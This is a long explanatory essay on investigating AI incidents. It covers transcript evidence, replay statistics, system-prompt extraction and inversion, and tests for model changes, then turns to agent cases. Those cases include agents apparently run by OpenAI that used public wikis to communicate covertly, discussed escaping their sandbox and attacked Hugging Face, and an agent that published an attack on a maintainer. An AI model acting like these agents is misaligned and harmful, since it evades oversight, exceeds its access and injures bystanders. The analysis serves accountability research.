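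A screenshot proves little by itself. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take the screenshot, so there is no image editing to detect. A screen recording of the whole conversation is harder to fake and shows what came before the bad reply. It can still mislead, because many chatbots let users save instructions on a settings page that never appears in the conversation. A user could save an instruction to be rude, then record the chatbot insulting them in reply to polite messages.

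A copy on the developer's servers is better evidence than one the user holds. Some chatbots let users publish a conversation at a link on the developer's site, where a forger could not easily alter it, though the page may leave out saved instructions. A data export is a file on the user's computer, so the user could edit it. The developer can compare the export with its own copy if it still has one.

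Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise black-box investigators to save transcripts with the times and whatever model version the system reports. Investigators can also compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. A hash from the day of the incident can show that nobody altered the transcript later, but not that the original was genuine.

The developer's response is often the most useful check, since the developer can normally look up the conversation. Microsoft said that people had crafted the prompts behind Copilot's disturbing replies, and OpenAI said that the Raine family's extracts needed more context. Both explanations imply that the chatbot wrote the words. A denial would be harder to assess, because outsiders cannot check it against the developer's logs.

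### Running the conversation again

Replay means sending the same messages again to see whether the behaviour recurs. One attempt shows almost nothing, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones. Turning this randomness off does not make replies fully repeatable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned for the first token of its reply kept fluctuating (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). This happens partly because servers process requests in batches, so other people's requests slightly affect the arithmetic.

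Suppose an investigator takes the conversation in which the shop's chatbot insulted a customer, removes the customer's goading, and runs this neutral version 300 times. The chatbot never insults anyone. If the true rate of insults is r, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − r)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.01.

If 300 runs of the neutral conversation produce no insult, the investigator can be 95% confident that it produces one less than about 1% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. But if a fault strikes one conversation in 10,000, 300 runs will miss it about 97% of the time. At that rate, the chatbot of a shop with 2,000 such conversations a day would still insult a polite customer about every five days. Ruling out a rate that low would take 30,000 clean runs. At ten seconds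 each, they would take three and a half days nonstop, and most consumer chatbot services would cut off the investigator's access long before then.

The 300 runs are more informative when compared with runs that include the goading. Suppose the investigator also replays the original conversation 300 times and gets 30 insults. The rate is then about 10% with the goading and at most about 1% without it. By the formula for the probability that an attack was necessary, the goading was needed for roughly 90% or more of those insults. The developer could fairly cite that result, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot never insults polite customers.

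Positive results are easier to interpret. If the neutral version produces even one insult, the fault can occur without an adversarial user. Six insults in 300 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3% for the true rate.

All of this applies only to the system the investigator tested, which may differ from the one in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a replay can depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed, the documents the model looked up, the state of its tools, and which server handled the request. The server can matter a great deal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Two people who sent the same message at the same moment could have got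 answers of different quality.

Unannounced updates are a bigger problem. If a developer repairs a fault before an outsider replays the conversation, the chatbot will behave well and the user's complaint will look exaggerated, even if the developer didn't intend this. A clean replay after such an update could mean that the fault was repaired, that it is rare, or that only an attacker could trigger it, and an outsider can't tell which from the outputs alone.

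### Recovering the hidden instructions

The simplest way for an outsider to read a system prompt that may have caused a failure is to ask the chatbot for it. This works surprisingly often, but developers can train the model to refuse or can filter its replies, and a chatbot that does answer may invent a plausible prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) therefore checks whether repeated answers agree and compares some of them with known texts, such as the Grok prompt that xAI published. Agreement alone is a weaker check, since a model could repeat the same invention.

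Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, offer some evidence about how accurate leaked system prompts are. They collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked or reconstructed, and most could not be verified. For five Claude models, however, they could compare a leaked prompt with one Anthropic had published. Four of the leaks contained 76% to 94% of the official text's five-word sequences, but the fifth contained only 38%. An outsider could not have known before the comparison which leak was the poor match.

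The leaked prompts were also 6.6 times as long as the published ones on average. Most of the extra text concerned tools, such as how the model should search the web. If the leaks are accurate, someone investigating a tool failure with only the published prompt won't see most of the relevant instructions. Patsakis and colleagues also found that thousands of words could change between releases, so even a perfect copy extracted after an incident may differ from the prompt in force when it happened.

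Another approach, called language model inversion, is to reconstruct the prompt from the chatbot's ordinary replies. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to infer the prompt from the probabilities that the first model assigns to possible next tokens. A hidden instruction to discuss gardening, for example, would make "soil" a little more likely.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens. Its method recovered 60% of one set of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, a fairly small open model, word for word, against 17% for the best earlier method. Hidden system prompts were much harder to recover. On a 100-point measure of how many words the real and recovered texts shared, the method scored 34 to 38 on two sets of system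 prompts, compared with 93 on the coding prompts. The method also needs the token probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, a method for guessing a chatbot's system prompt from its text outputs alone. The method sends the chatbot four ordinary requests, such as asking for 16 sentences that describe itself, and a trained model guesses the prompt from the 64 short outputs. For real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, the guesses were close in meaning to the originals but shared few exact phrases with them.

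The gist of a prompt is enough to copy a chatbot, but often not to investigate a failure. The line that harmed Claude Code in April 2026 set word limits in a long prompt, and a good summary could easily have left it out. Zhang and colleagues also describe a prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian unless the user types "CHANGE", which makes it act as a futurist. Without that keyword, their method would recover only the historian role. A rule that applies only when a customer mentions a lawyer would be equally hard to find, and an incident may well involve such a rule.

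A more basic limit is that different prompts can produce much the same reply. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model on reversed text, so that it predicts the previous token instead of the next one, and then use it to work backwards from a single reply to a possible prompt. The method can return several candidates, and they count a reconstruction as successful if it would lead to a similar reply, even if nobody typed that prompt.

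Suppose a screenshot shows a threatening reply but cuts off the user's message. Inversion, which infers a prompt from the output, might suggest both a hostile message and an innocent one. An investigator can run the innocent one to see whether it produces the threat. The result would be useful evidence about the chatbot's design, but it would not show what the user wrote.

### Testing whether the model has changed

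An investigator who plans to replay a conversation would want to know whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The investigator sends the same set of prompts to two endpoints (addresses where programs can query a model), or to one endpoint at two different times, and then tests whether the two batches of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

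Gao and colleagues compare replies to the same prompt position by position and count how often the characters or tokens match. Their statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average match within the first batch) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match between the batches).

If nothing has changed, replies should match as often between batches as within them, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose replies match at 24% of positions within each batch but at 18% between the two. The statistic is then 0.24 + 0.24 − (2 × 0.18) = 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the investigator shuffles all the replies into two random piles, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as 0.12, the investigator concludes that the two sources differ.

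Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had watermarked or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. With an average of 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. It could also often detect extra training on computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An update made for one purpose can therefore affect replies on different subjects.

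In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints advertised as running Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of one Perplexity endpoint differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

The test could use Meta's published weights as a reference, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run last month's ChatGPT or Gemini. For those systems, the test needs replies that somebody collected before the incident. The injured party will rarely have collected any, so continuous monitoring by third parties is valuable.

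Monitoring models for changes has become much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked the probabilities for a single output token. Hourly checks this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. They watched 189 endpoints for varying periods over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details. Their method works only where the company provides token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach provided them.

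The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model keeps producing both tokens, but even a small change to its weights can make it produce only one. Of 53 endpoints, 8 seemed to change within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when Together AI, a company that hosts open models, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

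These methods can show when a system changed but not what changed. New weights, an edited system prompt and different hardware can all alter the outputs, and any of them may be unrelated to the incident. A company can also defeat some tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that use a substitute model for only some requests, or that recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder to evade because it uses natural-looking prompts and sends each one only once.

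Most of this work covers API endpoints, which leaves another gap. The ChatGPT app adds its own system prompt, memory and filters, so an unchanged endpoint does not show that the app was unchanged. Agents also need different tests. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an agent's choice of tools.

### A process for investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun try to organise such methods into a procedure. They divide an investigation into four phases and describe what investigators can do in each phase at each of the three levels of access.

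| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, all logs | Logs, prompts, looked-up documents, tool traces | Inputs, outputs, timing |
| Preservation | Hash and sign weights and data; save earlier versions | Freeze copies of documents, logs and settings | Save transcripts, times and the reported version |
| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training examples; compare weights | Match up logs; replay with the parts the investigator controls | Probe the behaviour; build a substitute model to study |
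| Reporting | Detailed causal account | Probable cause, partial reconstruction | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence about causes |

Investigators should first collect whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule from ordinary computer forensics and rank the evidence from an AI system, starting with the most short-lived:

1. memory on the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite
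2. the full text the model received, including the system prompt and any documents it looked up
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the server's working memory
5. logs of requests and replies
6. the collection of documents the model can search
7. agents' action records and saved memories
8. the model's weights
9. training data and records of how the developer produced the model.

An injured party cannot easily get anything on this list. The items at the top are usually lost unless someone arranged beforehand to record them. Those at the bottom last for years, but the developer holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the long-lasting evidence is often the most informative, especially about where a fault came from. That seems right for a fault in training. But if someone hid instructions in a web page, the text the model received could settle where the fault came from, and that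 text is the second item on the list to disappear.

In one invented example, a financial firm's assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction. Tampered training examples or a corrupted document could be the cause, and the transaction means a weak check on transactions could be too. How confident an investigator can be about the cause depends on what they can access.

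The developer's high-confidence finding depends on tracing the behaviour to the tampered examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods are approximate and do not automatically prove a cause. The developer could strengthen its case by retraining a copy without the tampered examples and checking whether the steering stops.

The firm found that the suspicious document was not enough by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. Medium confidence is reasonable because the document might still have contributed in combination with something else, and the checks might have had bad rules.

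By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model. The regulator can build a substitute that imitates the original assistant and show that the substitute systematically behaves badly. But the regulator has no good way to measure how closely the substitute resembles the original, so it can reach only a low-confidence conclusion about the original.

That low grade should apply to the regulator's explanation, not to the harm. If the transcripts are genuine, the regulator can be sure that the assistant recommended the product. The grades also measure what each party could examine, not its motives. In this example the developer finds fault with its own training data, but a real developer might prefer to blame the firm's documents, and the regulator could not check that claim.

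### What model-version attestation would add

The regulator struggles largely because it doesn't know which system it is testing. The verifiable link that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose would address this. The developer could provide it by sending a signed digital receipt with each reply. The receipt would contain the time and hashes of the reply, the weights, the system prompt, the settings and the documents. Nobody can practically work back from a hash to a long document, so the system prompt could stay secret.

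A user could then prove that a transcript was genuine, because an edited reply would no longer match its receipt. Someone replaying a conversation could compare the old and new receipts to see whether the weights or the prompt had changed. If a court ordered the company to produce the system prompt, anyone could check whether it had handed over the right one.

A receipt would not explain why the model behaved as it did or bring back a deleted model, so the developer would also have to keep old versions for some time. The signature shows only what the company says it ran. Proving that the company ran it takes stronger methods, which require a lot of computation or are incomplete. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one cryptographic method, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another method, TOPLOC, needs less computation but still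 requires the company to cooperate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) mentions hardware attestation, in which a secure chip certifies what software is running. Any of these would have to be in place before an incident, and an injured user cannot arrange that.

### Marking causes as known or possible

Until developers provide such evidence, outsiders will often have to write about causes they cannot confirm. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a sensible way to do this, developed for the AI Incident Database. Annotators record what a system was for, what technology it used, and what technical faults led to the harm. They mark each entry as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than most but unconfirmed). They also link each entry to passages in the news reports and explain their reasons, so that readers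 can disagree with a particular step.

For the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were "known" and 51.32% "potential". The share of known causes was probably lower, because a system's purpose is nearly always obvious. Each incident had on average 1.20 labels for purpose, 2.43 for technology and 3.78 for faults. If the percentages cover all three types and every purpose label was "known", only about 39% of the technology and fault labels were "known".

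When reports give no technical details, annotators look at earlier incidents involving similar systems and ask experts what probably went wrong. This is a reasonable way to find candidate causes, but an early mistake can spread, because each entry that lists a cause as "potential" makes the same guess look more normal next time. Annotators should therefore not count a cause as common merely because many entries list it as possible.

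The labels would still have improved many accounts of AI incidents. In the DPD case, an annotator could mark it as known that Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot to swear and that it did. The OECD's summary stated as fact that the system update caused the swearing, but the annotator would mark that claim as only "potential".

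## Tracing agents from the records of the people they affected

Unlike a chatbot, an agent that edits a wiki or repeatedly queries a website leaves entries in the page histories and server logs of people who never chose to use it. Those people can sometimes work out who was running the agent, but they rarely learn why it acted.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a German programming site, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In late August 2026, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found thousands of recent posts there while searching the web for unauthorised agents. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. On 4 September they published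 a report attributing the posts to OpenAI's agents, with the data attached so that others could check it.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. Other news reports give 17,000 posts or more than 15,000 edits, perhaps because they counted different things. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. Activity fell to zero on 22 June and resumed briefly, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July.

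Showing that software had written the posts was fairly easy. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is one every 47 seconds, day and night. An ordinary spam program could post that fast, but these posters addressed one another as agents and traded answers to research questions of the kind AI companies use in tests. Identifying who ran the agents was harder, because even if they used OpenAI's models, an outside customer could have been running them.

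| Evidence | What it supports | Does it point to OpenAI's own agents over a customer's? |
|---|---|---|
| About half the names suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26" | A link to OpenAI or its models | Hardly; an agent can sign any name |
| Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft Azure | The agents ran in a cloud that OpenAI sometimes uses | No; Azure has many other customers |
| The questions looked like a test for AI models | Somebody was training or testing a model | A little; other companies also run such tests |
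| Visitors came from internet addresses registered to OpenAI | People at OpenAI knew about the wiki | Somewhat; OpenAI might also look into a customer's agents |
| The posts stopped soon after those visits | OpenAI could stop the agents | More strongly, though OpenAI can also suspend a customer |

The visits and the stop are the best evidence, and they are much stronger together. Suppose an investigator initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and judges that a visit followed by a sudden stop is six times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's own as under the other explanation. The probability that they were OpenAI's own then rises from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%. The names and the Azure addresses are roughly as likely under either explanation, so they barely change that probability, and finding many more posts signed "OpenAI" would add little.

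This argument works only if OpenAI employees visited before the posts stopped. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) describes repeated visits by employees "after the episode", and visits that came only afterwards could not explain why it ended. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the visits to 21 and 22 June, just before the posts stopped. Both could be right if the employees kept coming back. Even if the visits came first, the posts might have stopped for another reason, such as the test finishing.

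Records existed that would have shown which of the two explanations was right. Microsoft should know who was renting the Azure addresses, and OpenAI should know which accounts were using its models. The researchers had neither company's records, and according to Ars Technica, they called the link to OpenAI an educated guess.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the guess the next day in a statement, reported by Satter, that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. Outsiders can rarely check an attribution like this with the company that holds the records. The admission is also more believable than a denial would have been, because it was against OpenAI's interest.

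One correct guess does not show how often the method works, though. Companies have little reason to comment on agents that are not theirs, and if a company stays silent about its own agents, a correct attribution looks unproven. The confirmed cases will therefore tend to be those where the outside evidence was already embarrassing to the company.

The confirmation also covered less than the researchers had claimed. OpenAI did not say what it knew about the wiki or when it found out (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). It is still an inference from the logs that its staff saw the posts in June and shut the agents down. Willison wondered whether training had taught later agents which wiki to use, and asked OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI also disputed an outside expert's description of some of the activity as attempted hacking.

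It is unclear how many sites the statement covered. Satter's report refers to wiki sites in the plural, but about a week after the researchers' report, Axios wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one.

### The silence before the report

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki episode weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. If the log evidence is right, somebody at OpenAI had looked at the wiki more than ten weeks before the story came out. Both accounts can be true, because the employees who saw the posts in June may not have told the company's leaders.

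OpenAI first responded on 4 September, saying it could not comment on a report it had not seen, since Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it in advance. OpenAI could reasonably object to being asked about findings it had not read, but it did not need the report to know what its own agents had done. It also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison pointed out that this denial is narrow, because the sources had said that resistance came from several people, including legal advisers.

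Mowshowitz calls the silence a cover-up. He points out that OpenAI left the wiki out of both its 26 August technical report on Hugging Face and its 31 August reply to members of Congress, although he thinks one of their questions clearly covered it. OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. That is a fair reason to leave the wiki out of the technical report but a weaker one for the letter, since Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague had asked whether the company knew of similar cases.

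The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its designers did not intend, much like others it had already published, but had handled Hugging Face as a security incident. Staff may well have seen the events this way, which would explain the silence without any plan to conceal. Willison thought a cover-up would have made no sense anyway, because the evidence was on public websites. But very few people had been looking at those websites, and nobody outside OpenAI had connected the posts to the company until the researchers did.

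The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before September, a regulator knew about the agents while the wiki's maintainers did not. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI had still not contacted him.

### Following the traces to other sites

Once the researchers had published their data, others could search other sites for the same traces. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six individuals or groups in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many looked for similar usernames, or for strings of data that appeared on both DseWiki and another site around the same time. Others looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit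 CivAI counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everybody it spoke to put the number above ten.

A long random string that appears in two places in the same week is strong evidence that the posts share a source or that one copied the other. A shared question is much weaker evidence, because two companies can give their agents the same test. The matches only link one set of posts to another, so they would all have pointed to the wrong company if the original attribution to OpenAI had been wrong.

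Anyone who has read the published report can now sign posts "OpenAIResearcher" and copy the agents' style, so any post that appeared after 4 September may be an imitation. Posts from May and June are less likely to be imitations, provided that their dates come from a server or an archive and not from the posts themselves.

Some of the best records belonged to people who were neither victims nor developers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the public statistics page of Vanderbilt University's link shortener had logged the agents' queries about crime data. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used the history of a service that scans web pages for security problems. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found about 30,000 scans there that may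 have come from agents. They rated some of the evidence higher confidence and some moderate, and linked "at least some" of the activity to the agents already attributed to OpenAI. They traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, with possible signs from November 2025.

A week later the lab reported on more traces, some from a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes failed hacking attempts against an American Education Department site and Canada's national archive. Agents had sent the American site more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, during the busiest week on DseWiki. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) quotes Transluce as saying that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics were consistent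 with earlier activity.

This caution was sensible, because the data the agents sought from the Education Department seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a test that Google published and any developer can use. The date and methods point towards OpenAI, but they would also fit another company running similar agents on the same test. News readers might have missed this doubt. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press story from five days before the lab's report, describes the agents as "appearing to originate from OpenAI".

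OpenAI disclosed the same week that its agents had also used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Transluce had sent OpenAI details of some of the activity on government sites. Outside traces can therefore be useful even when they aren't enough to attribute the activity, because the developer can use them to decide where to look in its own logs.

### Hugging Face could not name the model

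In July 2026 Hugging Face had far better records of an attack than DseWiki had of its visitors, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used AI models to rebuild the timeline, identify the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours rather than the days it would normally have expected.

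All this showed in detail what the attacker had done, but Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It later said that the main one was "a highly capable, internal-only research model", which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Both of Hugging Face's guesses were wrong because they assumed that an attacker had picked a model available to outsiders. Hugging Face was closer in thinking that the agents' software looked like a tool for security research, since OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test.

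DseWiki's visitors were easier to identify partly because they kept signing their work. The amount of evidence mattered less than whether any of it helped establish identity. Seventeen thousand commands can show what an intruder wanted and how skilled it was, but many different operators could have sent the same commands.

The developer is not always the first to know about an incident. Willison gives 19 July as the day OpenAI discovered the attack, which would be three days after Hugging Face published its account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies at first gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in. An investigator with only one company's account would not have known that any of it was open to question.

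Redwood Research then found in OpenAI's internal records that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned about the other 500 or so from its own logs, because they stayed out of the attack. The researchers also had the models' written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues recommend as evidence of an incident's causes, but people who have studied the case still disagree about why the agents acted as they did.

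### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Finding out why an agent acted is even harder when its operator is a private individual. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of agent incidents, also distinguishes actor attribution from causal explanation, and a case from February 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code, and he rejected it because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

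The agent's account had published the post, and the public record of the rejected change showed an obvious motive. At least three explanations fit those facts. The agent may have decided on the attack by itself, its operator may have told it to retaliate, or a person may have written the post and let the agent take the blame. The text was not enough to tell which was true, because a language model can write an angry post equally fluently whether or not someone asks for it.

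Shambaugh later found that the account had been active day and night for about 59 hours, with the attack appearing roughly eight hours into that stretch. No single person keeps that up, so software almost certainly produced most of the activity. But an operator could have typed "write something about this guy" in a few seconds without leaving a gap in the public activity.

The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a kind of experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, the assistant that users install themselves. The operator said they mostly sent it short messages, and had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. They also released the file that set the agent's personality, which contained an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down".

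The personality file was the most useful addition because it offers an explanation between the agent acting on its own initiative and the operator ordering the attack. Someone who tells an agent never to back down and then leaves it unsupervised makes an attack on a stranger more likely, even without asking for one. However, an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own personality file, and the operator could not say exactly where every line had come from. If the agent had added "Don't stand down" itself, the line would be weaker evidence of what the operator wanted.

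The rest of the account is hard to check. An operator who had ordered the attack would have reason to deny it, and an anonymous one risks little by lying. Shambaugh still thought it most likely that the agent had acted without being told to, and the long run of activity gives that view some support. The evidence that could settle the question would be in OpenClaw's records on the operator's computer. The AI companies could not easily have supplied it, because the operator had used models from several providers and no single provider would have seen everything.

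With those records, an investigator could look for an instruction to retaliate. If there was none, they could rerun the agent's response to the rejection with and without the line "Don't stand down" to test whether it was a but-for cause of the retaliation. Neither result would excuse the operator, who gave the agent a public blog and did not read what it published.

### What the timing of posts can show

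The same question arose about thousands of accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some posts in which agents appeared to found religions or turn against humanity spread widely. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li studied when each account posted to try to find out whether people were behind them.

Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals to check for tasks. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly. A person who prompts it by hand will interrupt that pattern by sending several messages in a burst and then stopping to sleep.

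Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Take two accounts that each make six posts over 20 hours. The gaps between the posts, in minutes, are:

- Account A: 240, 245, 235, 250, 230
- Account B: 10, 20, 10, 40, 1,120

Both have a mean gap of 240 minutes. For account A, the differences from the mean are 0, 5, −5, 10 and −10. Their squares add up to 250, and dividing by the five gaps gives a variance of 50. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1 minutes, so

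coefficient of variation = 7.1 / 240 ≈ 0.03.

For account B, the squared differences add up to 968,600. The variance is 193,720 and the standard deviation is about 440 minutes, so

coefficient of variation = 440 / 240 ≈ 1.83.

Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, values above 1 as a sign of human influence, and values in between as unclear. Account A looks like a scheduled agent, and account B looks like one under human influence. By this measure, about 15% of the active accounts were autonomous and about 55% were under human influence. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

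Dividing by the mean lets an investigator compare an agent that activates every half hour with one that activates every four hours. But the measure only describes timing, and several things besides human intervention can make timing irregular.

An agent may wake on schedule but usually not post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one waking in ten therefore has a coefficient of about 0.95, close to the range that Li associates with people, even though no human intervened. An agent that wakes whenever somebody replies to it could have a higher coefficient, because its timing would depend on other people's.

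Interruptions have a similar effect. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the period Li studied. If account A had five gaps of exactly 240 minutes and a sixth of 2,640 minutes because of a shutdown, its score would be about 1.4. An investigator has to leave such gaps out, or an interruption will make an automated account look like one run by a person.

People can also fool the method deliberately with a few lines of code. Someone who wants a post to look like an agent's own idea can write it and have a program publish it at the agent's next scheduled time. Someone who wants to hide an agent can add random delays. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a standard choice for random waits, their coefficient of variation is 1 in the long run.

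Regular posting is evidence that a schedule determined when an agent published, but it is much weaker evidence about who decided what to publish. This is the most serious problem with using timing to assign blame, and it can arise without any attempt to deceive. If an operator tells an agent at noon to attack a critic, and the agent does so at its next scheduled run at four o'clock, the timing is perfectly regular even though the idea was entirely the operator's.

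The method also needs a reasonable number of posts from each account. It would have been little use on DseWiki, where 18,000 messages under 3,700 names average fewer than five per name, which leaves fewer than four gaps between messages. Pooling all the messages would not have helped, because hundreds of regular schedules mixed together can look random.

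## Why developers blame users, and how the public responds

Outsiders who cannot see a company's records often have to rely on its explanation of an incident. The company may believe that explanation and may be right, but some explanations would damage the company much less than others.

### What each side gains

Blaming users helps a company in court. Proof of misuse can reduce what the company owes a user who sues, and occasionally defeats the claim, whereas plaintiffs can usually use a company's admission of fault against it. Blaming users also helps the company's business. Other customers have little to fear if hostile users caused the failure, and the company can respond by banning some accounts and blocking a few phrases. A fault in the model would affect every business that rents it, and fixing it might take months of retraining.

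Developers can also blame users in good faith. After a failure, a company's engineers read the logs, and hostile messages are often the most striking thing in them. The engineers can then conclude that the attack caused the failure when they have only established that somebody attacked.

But blaming a user looks cruel when the user is also the victim. In its answer to the court, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy and said he had misused ChatGPT. It may have felt it had little choice, because a defendant can lose the right to use a defence that it leaves out of its answer. A company faces no such pressure to blame users in a press statement. If it does, later evidence may contradict it, which can do more damage than the original failure.

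Companies can get credit for accepting fault. Bryson at first saw no need to write more than a few tweets about Tay, because Microsoft had accepted responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who, by her account, insisted that anyone who thought he was responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

Critics also have an interest in who gets blamed. Plaintiffs' lawyers benefit from blaming the design entirely, because the developer can pay and the court will not reduce a blameless client's award. Rivals gain if the public thinks one company's product is defective, but not if people decide that all chatbots are dangerous, so a rival with the same weakness may prefer to blame the users. Journalists need short headlines, which rarely have room for two causes. Even the attackers may want the blame, since a prankster who says he broke a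 famous chatbot is boasting. His confession is therefore weaker support for the company's account than it seems.

### How companies choose a response

PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* lists denial, apology and excuse among the main strategies organisations use. Blaming users can be a denial if the company says its system worked and somebody attacked it. It can also be an excuse if the company admits the failure but says it could not have prevented it.

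An influential theory of this choice comes from Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher. He advises companies to match their response to how responsible they already look, and he sorts crises into three groups:

- In victim crises, such as product tampering or a false rumour, the company looks like one of the injured parties and people hold it least responsible.
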